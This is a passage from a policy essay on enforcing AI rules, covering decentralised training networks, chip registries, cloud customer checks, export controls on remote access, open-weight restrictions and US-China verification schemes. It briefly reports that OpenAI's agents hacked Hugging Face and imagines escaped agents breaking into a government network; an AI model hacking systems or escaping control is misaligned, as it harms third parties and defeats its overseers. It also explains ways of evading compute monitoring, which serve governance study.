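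A dispute over Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI organised its run, concerns how much control individuals can have over a supposedly leaderless system. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a month after announcing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant AI's projects and of controlling the three-person group that approves upgrades. Steeves denied being able to stop payments and said he had no more privileges than any other holder of the network's coin. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Whichever account is correct, a regulator investigating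 the network could start by questioning the people named in the dispute.

### The Tornado Cash precedent

The nearest precedent for software without an operator is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop its core code. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using it. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the program, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub, a site for sharing code, suspended the developers' accounts, and the program's main website went offline. But the program kept running because nobody could switch it off.

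Six users challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions statute let the Treasury block property, and the court held that code nobody can own or control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Prosecutors did better against the people who built Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Both men contested their convictions. American prosecutors had also charged a third founder, Roman Semenov, who was still at large when Storm went on trial. Later in August 2025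 a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new licensing charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers do not control users' money.

Governments could punish the founders of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash but could not turn off the program. A training run is easier to stop, because it needs expensive hardware for weeks and a steady supply of contributors. A finished open-weight model is more like Tornado Cash, since no court can recall the copies. Prosecutors would also have a weaker case against an AI project's founders. Money laundering was already a serious crime when Pertsev and Storm wrote Tornado Cash's code, but training a dangerous model is not a crime in itself in the United States.

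### Finding a run and stopping it

Hundreds of small sites attract far less attention than a frontier data centre, but this matters less for an open project, which has to advertise for contributors. Pluralis published a dashboard of its run, and Covenant's contributors registered on a public blockchain. An official could follow either project or even join it. Governments are more likely to lack the authority to act on projects like these than to be unaware of them.

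A single organisation that secretly spread its chips across many places would be harder to find, although this is distributed rather than decentralised training. Rahman found that rules based only on the size of a computing cluster leave a gap, and that exploiting it costs far more as the training run grows. The simulation behind this finding extrapolates well beyond any published experiment, so the general pattern is more reliable than the cost estimates.

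Even if officials find a run, they may struggle to stop it. The software has to keep training when home computers drop out without warning, so it can also keep training if a court orders some of the owners to stop. During Pluralis's run, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout.

But the existing systems all have central parts that a government could target. A single program decides who may join a Pluralis run, and the company hosts the services that monitor the run and save its progress. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a program that scored each contribution and chose up to 20 for each round. Contributors also exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large American internet company. An order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare would probably have interrupted the run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project was yet fully decentralised,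 although some intend to be.

Decentralisation could also make models harder to control after training. Running a large open-weight model for many users normally takes data-centre chips, so a government can act against whoever supplies them. If volunteers ran the model over a peer-to-peer network, there might be no such supplier. Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

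Pluralis wants to go further and make it impossible for any participant to obtain a model's complete weights. Avraham and colleagues present this mainly as a way for contributors to share in the model's value. The design would have mixed effects on enforcement. A court could not order one participant to hand over the model for testing. But nobody could publish the weights either, so shutting down the network might eliminate the model.

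### What decentralisation offers

Supporters of decentralised training want to stop a few companies from controlling the most capable AI. Kryś and colleagues take seriously the idea that decentralised training could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. A model that thousands of people helped train would also be harder for one company to withdraw or one government to censor.

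The projects so far have not spread power very widely. A contributor to Covenant-72B needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz, whose company makes a competing system. Pluralis has shown that owners of ordinary graphics cards can take part, but only in training a much smaller model. Large companies can also adopt any better training method these projects invent and run it on far more chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, and think export controls on chips are as relevant as before.

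The other main benefit is privacy. Each site can train on its own data and send only changes to the weights, so the owners of private conversations or car recordings would not have to give them to an AI company. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad. But those changes can reveal something about the data, so a project would need further protection. The Covenant and Pluralis runs did not test this benefit, because both trained mostly on public web text.

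These benefits are a good reason not to ban the technique outright. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by how much risk it adds to what is already available, and think governments may not need to intervene if it stays far behind the frontier. Covenant-72B adds very little risk by that standard, because it is weaker than many models that anyone can already download.

### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

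If decentralised or secretly distributed runs do become dangerous, governments will need ways to find them that don't depend on spotting a large building. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and studied how to enforce strict international limits on training, recommends chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip, when it changes hands and when it goes out of use. Spreading a training run across many sites wastes compute, so it takes more chips than the same run in one data centre, and a large unexplained purchase would stand out in the registry. The registry would work better if chips could verify their location.

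A registry would miss the millions of chips already in use unless their owners declared them. If it covered only data-centre chips, it would also miss the consumer cards in Pluralis's network, but registering every gamer's computer would be intrusive for little benefit. Chips that measured their own computation would give regulators more information, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

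Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware. A training run spread across hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. The chip smuggling bill that the Senate passed in May would reward tips about illegal exports, and Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training. Rahman's programme would require new legislation in the United States.

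Short-notice inspections could confirm a tip. The United States and Russia used them to check each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 a year. Evidence from one site, such as records of which other machines it exchanged data with, could reveal the rest of a network. But inspectors would have to visit several sites at about the same time, because a training run can continue after losing some of them.

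Rahman rates both registries and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups. Against a government that trains a model in secret, registries are only moderately effective and whistleblower programmes are weak, because one country's rewards and legal protection do little for an informant in another. Similarly, inspectors could enter a foreign government's sites only with its consent.

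## Reaching small labs and open models through intermediaries

A small lab typically rents chips from a cloud provider, publishes its weights on another company's website and distributes its app through Apple or Google. A government that can't find or sue the lab can instead require these intermediaries to check their customers, keep records or refuse service. There are far fewer intermediaries than developers, and most have offices and assets within a court's reach.

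Intermediaries already enforce rules in other industries. Airlines, for example, have to verify passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes deny boarding (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). Five kinds of business could do something similar for AI.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can block | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Who pays, which chips they use and for how long | Use of its chips | US: export licences for chips in some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |
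| Model host | Who uploads a model, the files and the number of downloads | Future downloads | EU: act on notices of illegal content |
| App store | The app, its developer and downloads by country | New downloads and updates | China: check AI apps before listing them; EU: verify traders and act on notices |
| Seller of model access | Accounts, payments and usually the prompts and answers | An account, a request or a whole country | Sanctions law; no general identity check in the US |
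| Payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | Payments | Money-laundering and sanctions law; nothing specific to AI |

### Customer checks in the cloud

Banks have to establish who their customers are before opening an account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

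1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP, high enough to leave out nearly all customers, and revises it regularly.
2. The provider works out each customer's total from the chip-hours it already bills.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it). It also asks what the compute is for.
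4. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile, such as a company with strong links to a country of concern and no clear source of funds. The government can tell the provider to refuse them.
5. The provider keeps watching for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour, so reaching a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost more than $17 million. Few customers spend that much, and their providers probably know them well already.

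Cloud providers' checks can reveal that a large training run took place, but not whether the developer took proper precautions. Heim and colleagues think billing and usage data could show whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the customer has used. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. A provider can't tell what data a customer trains on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

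The largest developers present a different problem, because many own their data centres or are closely tied to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would extend the rules to internal use, since a company like Google could otherwise avoid them by having no outside customer to check. But regulators already know about Google, and customer checks are most useful for finding developers they don't yet know about.

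Each provider sees only the compute it supplies. A customer that one provider refuses can go to another, and a customer that uses several providers may look small to each of them. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, and they ask the government to publish guidance because American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with this risk. Banks have had a partial solution since 2001, when Congress protected them from lawsuits for telling one another about suspected money laundering, but cloud providers have no equivalent protection.

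### The 2024 proposal and remote access to chips

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any training large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule would also have let the department restrict service to particular customers or countries. American customers were exempt, so the rule would not have helped officials find an unknown lab in Texas.

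The department never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the proposal's AI reporting duty, but he left in place the order from his first term that was the basis for the identity checks.

Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS, which runs the export controls, did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use controlled chips in a foreign data centre without a licence for the service. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling inquiry, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies.

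In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to let BIS license remote access directly. An earlier version of the bill did not pass the Senate, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). In June, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, was still urging Congress to pass the new version. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill introduced that month, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS.

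BIS then acted under its existing powers. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and regulates the chips instead of the cloud service. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Sellers and data centres must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

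"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s. In a year, they would perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ useful operations, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough compute to train a capable model, but a training run at California's threshold would take them about ten years at a single site.

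The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work as a single system. It does not appear to count what a company rents from unconnected operators, so the lack of information sharing weakens this rule too. The official summary also refers only to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule, although the House bill could cover that case.

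Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to any operator that expects to buy newer American chips. But Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of past services are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, but BIS's small staff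 will have to process the licences.

### What banks' experience suggests

Customer checks in banking are expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and has an interest in showing the burden is large. Checks by cloud providers should cost far less, because a high compute threshold would cover only a small number of companies, while banks have to check millions of ordinary people.

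The American banking rules also took a long time to work: regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers then split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress later made this a crime. A compute threshold would need a similar ban, and regulators would need to penalise a provider early.

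Criminals also hide behind shell companies. In January 2024 the Treasury began requiring companies registered in the United States to name the people who control them, but in March 2025 it exempted American companies. Cloud providers can ask their customers who controls them, but they will have few official records to check the answers against.

Even established compliance systems can fail. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after failing to automatically monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over six years. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize well under 1% of laundered money. Bank records still help investigators who already have a suspect. Cloud records would probably be most useful in the same way, for example to identify who trained a model that had caused harm. They would be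 less reliable for stopping a dangerous training run before it finished.

### Model hosts and app stores

A model host such as Hugging Face can inspect a model's files, remove the model or require users to identify themselves before downloading it, but it cannot see what they do with their copies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal promptly with notices of illegal content, and they risk liability if they knowingly leave it up. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most civil suits over what users post. Neither law requires hosts to test models for dangerous capabilities.

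When one host removes a model, users can upload it to another. In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a site for image-generating models, to ban those built to imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found that users had reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

App stores control a narrower route to users, and Italy's action against DeepSeek is an example of that route being closed. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

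Removing the app stopped new downloads, but people who already had it could keep using it. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model remained on Hugging Face, and Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on the day the app disappeared. These copies mattered little to a privacy regulator, because a model running on Microsoft's servers or a user's own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. If Italy had objected to the model's capabilities, removing the app would have accomplished little.

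South Korea got more from the same kind of pressure. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator intervened, and restored them in late April with a revised privacy policy. The company had few assets there that a court could seize, but it wanted South Korean users.

Intermediaries often obey faster than developers because they have less at stake. A 2024 American law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing TikTok under Chinese ownership. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app as the deadline arrived in January 2025, and restored it in February only after the Trump administration assured them that it would not penalise them.

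Intermediaries' willingness to obey also makes mistakes likely. If an intermediary faces a huge penalty for serving the wrong customer and none for refusing an innocent one, it will refuse too many customers. A small lab that loses its cloud account may have no money to sue and no other supplier. Rules for intermediaries therefore need to include a way to appeal, with written reasons and a deadline for the answer.

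### Sellers of model access and payment firms

A company that sells access to a model on its own servers is best placed to see how people use that model. The company can usually read prompts, refuse requests and close accounts. Some companies already check customers voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for identity documents before letting them use certain advanced models, and that September Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities.

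Ansari explains that these checks are harder to run than checks on training. A training customer is usually a large company that commits to a long job, while customers for model access send huge numbers of small requests, many written by programs. Reading every request also intrudes on privacy much more than counting chip-hours does. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 proposed tools for monitoring and controlling a model's use already have a commercial basis, but that none is adequate against a state-backed operator that runs the model itself.

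Criminals have found ways around the account checks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Stricter identity checks might reduce the resale of accounts, but would not stop attackers from using open models.

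Payment firms can put severe pressure on a commercial service, as they did with Civitai. But they know little about what a customer does with a model, and a free download involves no payment. American officials also need legal authority to demand that payment firms drop a service. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that an Illinois sheriff had violated the First Amendment by pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off Backpage, a classified advertising site.

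### Whether to restrict open weights

Once thousands of people have a model's weights, intermediaries can only make the model harder to obtain and use. Some people therefore want governments to make developers test their models before publishing the weights, and to prohibit publication if a model gives, for example, substantial help with making a pathogen. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk might already require this for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the Commission has not used it that way.

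The United States has moved in the opposite direction. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights but exempted open ones. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control, as Morrison Foerster notes.

Opponents of restricting open models argue that it would entrench the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to models they keep on their own servers, so a ban on publishing similar models would remove their cheapest competition. Universities and small companies would lose models they can study and adapt, and countries without a frontier developer would depend on foreign companies that can change their terms or withdraw. These losses are real, but their size depends on where the limit is set. A limit that covered only models with serious biological capabilities would leave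 nearly every current open model available.

The objection that a ban would not reach developers in other countries is harder to answer. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so an American or European ban would leave those models online, and people there could still download them. Ansari cites Gomes's related argument that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. A country that acted alone would accept most of the economic cost for a small gain in safety, unless its own developers were well ahead of everyone else's.

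Supporters reply that anyone who has the weights still needs data-centre chips to serve many users, and a government can have access to those chips cut off. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights fill 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100 chips. Serving millions of people would take many sets of chips, each large enough to hold the weights.

This is a good reply about mass use, but it doesn't cover a single determined attacker. Eight B200 chips can hold the same model with memory to spare, and a full day costs $1,200 at the $50 an hour that Covenant's contributors paid. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. A check designed for large training runs wouldn't detect eight chips, which are only about 2% of the limit in the new American rule.

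A middle position would leave publication unrestricted but regulate hosting and use. Hosts could require identification before anyone downloaded a risky model, and companies that ran open models for others would have to add filters. Ansari notes that such controls can remain in place after someone has trained away the model's own safeguards. But a cloud provider can't easily tell which model a customer is running on rented chips, so these controls would work best on companies that openly offer a named model to the public. They would stop casual misuse, which is probably most misuse, but miss skilled attackers.

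Others accept that capabilities will spread and would put the effort into defences instead. The British agency's report supports this view for hacking. It found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones the agency had seen. Closing open models would also not have stopped the attackers who used resold accounts. Biological defences can take much longer to put in place, since a company can install a software update overnight but a country may need years to build up vaccine production and screening for dangerous DNA orders.

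Restriction could still help by delaying a dangerous capability, even if another country eventually published it. The delay would have little value unless people used the time. Nine months would be enough to fix many software flaws if officials warned the people responsible for the software, but would be much less useful against a pathogen.

The strongest case is for a narrow limit on open models that could help cause mass deaths, with a short review before publication. If a review delays a harmless model by three months, the developer can still publish it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after publication. The evidence for restricting open models because of ordinary hacking is much weaker. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act. Models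 have become far more capable since then, so its conclusion needs retesting, especially in biology.

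## Agreements between governments

A limit on open models in one country does little if developers in another keep publishing them. Many other rules for frontier developers have the same weakness, so governments have an interest in enforcing them together, although each also has an interest in letting others go first.

### Why governments hold back

Suppose governments A and B each decide whether to enforce strict rules on their frontier developers. A higher number means a better outcome for that government.

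| | B enforces | B does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| A enforces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A does not enforce | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If government B enforces, government A gets 3 by enforcing too and 4 by not enforcing. If B does not enforce, A gets 0 by enforcing and 1 by not enforcing. A therefore does better by not enforcing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both enforced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies the claim that rules at home only help rivals.

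The claim depends on the lone enforcer's payoff of 0, which assumes that a government gains nothing by enforcing alone. But rules also reduce accidents at home. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which is based in New York, so a rule that prevented the attack would have benefited Americans whatever China did. Suppose such benefits raise the lone enforcer's payoff from 0 to 2. If B does not enforce, A now gets 2 by enforcing and 1 by not enforcing, so A enforces. Each government would still prefer that only the other enforced, because it would then get 4, so both may refuse to enforce in the hope that the other will. The lone enforcer would also still benefit from an agreement, because it would get 3 instead of 2.

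How many governments need to agree depends on the rule. China requires approval for chatbots without waiting for other countries, and its companies still publish the best open-weight models. Incident reports are a small burden for a developer, and protecting weights from theft puts rivals at a disadvantage. The argument that a country should wait for others is weak for rules like these, but much stronger for a long halt to training, which could make a country lose its lead.

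Governments also deal with each other year after year, so the threat of ending an agreement can discourage cheating. Take the original payoffs, and suppose both governments enforce until one catches the other cheating, after which neither enforces again. Let δ be the value a government places on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now, and let k be the number of years that cheating stays hidden. An honest government gets 3 every year. A cheat gets 4 for k years and 1 from then on. Honesty pays if

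δᵏ ≥ 1/3

If δ is 0.8, the agreement can survive as long as cheating is detected within about five years. If a government thinks a short lead in AI could be decisive, δ might be 0.5, and the limit falls to about 19 months. An agreement on frontier AI therefore needs fast detection more than severe penalties.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

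Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, the two governments published separate statements with nearly identical commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs mainly in calling the technology "super intelligence". In these passages, the governments did not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify any consequence for failing to report.

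The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's escaped agents broke into a Chinese government network, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early warning from Washington could persuade them otherwise. But the warning can only help if Chinese officials take the call, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

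On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

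Trump and Xi also issued a joint "peace declaration" with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarises its main points as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and does not list AI among them. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

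So far, China and the United States have promised in writing to talk and to set up a channel. The assurance about military AI comes from Bessent's account. None of these commitments obliges either government to restrain a company. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

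### Wider cooperation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national security and lets governments choose how to apply its principles to private companies. Governments report on their progress to a conference of members, which cannot impose fines.

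About 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration at France's AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

AI safety institutes cooperate on technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, launched an international network in November 2024. Members have run joint tests of models, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes together tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. This testing depends on the developers' consent. Its main value for a future treaty is in helping governments agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, which they must do before they can limit them together.

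### Checking compliance without trust

Two rival governments would need to check each other's compliance. They could do it in four steps:

1. Each government declares its large data centres, their owners and the number of chips in each.
2. The other government looks for undeclared sites, using satellite images, infrared images of waste heat, electricity use and trade records.
3. Inspectors visit at short notice and count the chips.
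4. Inspectors check what the chips have been doing, from records or from the hardware itself.

Electricity use gives a rough upper limit on a site's compute. An H100 in a data centre draws about 1.25 kilowatts, or perhaps 1.7 with cooling. A site drawing 100 megawatts could therefore run about 60,000 of them, enough for roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If its owner had declared 20,000 chips, inspectors would have reason to visit. But inspectors can't tell from power use alone whether a site is training AI or modelling the climate, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Monitoring also misses small runs. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

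The fourth step is the hardest. In one proposed method, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy at the time, so that it can't alter the copies later. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results. If the developer falsified a fraction f of the intervals and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

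1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a developer falsifies 5% of the intervals in its record of a training run, checking 60 intervals at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false one. The two governments could run these checks on a computer cluster that both trust, so inspectors would never take the model away. Existing versions of the method are not provably secure, and it can't reveal a training run that the developer never recorded.

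Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 hardware-related measures by how close they are to use. The most important ones for a treaty are these:

| Measure | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Ready now | Takes many staff and can't monitor continuously |
| Trade records | Ready now | Show where chips went, not what they do |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough detection | Can't identify AI training by itself |
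| Chip registry | Near-term | Misses undeclared chips |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Reveal nothing about a chip's use |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research | Misses unrecorded runs |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research | Give great power to whoever controls them |
| Chips that train only with several governments' approval | Speculative | No prototype, and no rule for a government that doesn't answer |

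The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. But the general pattern is convincing, because most of the measures that are ready are ways to count chips or monitor buildings, while enforcing a treaty that limits training also requires checking what the chips are being used for.

New chip features are unlikely to be widespread before the early 2030s, so a treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely on inspectors. Governments can require such features only while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that advantage to erode sometime between 2032 and 2036.

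Hardware checks also have to work when a hostile government owns the hardware. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. A secret weakness added at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends designing chips so that tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way.

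### The strictest proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI far more capable than people, and they think building it soon could lead to human extinction. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

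The training limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times that amount in 2024. The limit on clusters follows from the training limit, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations. But 100 such clusters, linked without losing efficiency, could do it in less than three weeks. The coalition would therefore have to track individual chips as well as clusters.

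The ban on research is needed because better training methods reduce the computation required to reach a given capability. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10²² in two years, which 16 chips could perform in seven weeks. The coalition would have to keep lowering both limits or stop the improvements.

The agreement faces serious practical objections. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so the registration rule would cover many universities and small companies. China would have to declare hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips whose owners have good reason to hide them. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

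The plan would also restrict liberty. A government enforcing it would have to decide which research is too dangerous to pursue, and in the United States a ban on publishing ideas would face a First Amendment challenge. Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry.

The two strongest states would hold most of the power to decide who may train a model, and countries with few chips would live under limits they had little part in setting. Ansari discusses a proposal to require approval from most or all of a defined group of governments, but nobody has worked out the proposal in detail. Defenders of a ban can reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power in whichever company or country wins.

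The disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. If both governments believed that an unchecked race would probably end in disaster for everyone, cheating on an agreement would be worth less than 4, say 2. Each government would then prefer to enforce, which is worth 3, as long as it expected the other to do so, and verification would mainly have to reassure each that the other was enforcing. A government that thinks the risk is small has no reason to accept these burdens, and neither Washington nor Beijing has behaved as if it thought the risk was large.

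### Nuclear inspection and money laundering

Nuclear inspection is the precedent people cite most often. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every state without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. The agency compares each state's records with what inspectors find. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

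The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is enforceable because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few states can make either. The plants are large, and instruments can detect the material's radiation. Suppliers can refuse to sell equipment to a state that rejects inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a state to the UN Security Council. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

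Like plutonium, advanced chips are scarce, expensive and countable, but they give off no radiation that would reveal them at a border, and people can copy a finished model's weights without any chips changing hands. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept the inspections it requires of others. An AI agreement would have to start with those two countries. Nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia are a closer match, but they depend on the political relationship. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

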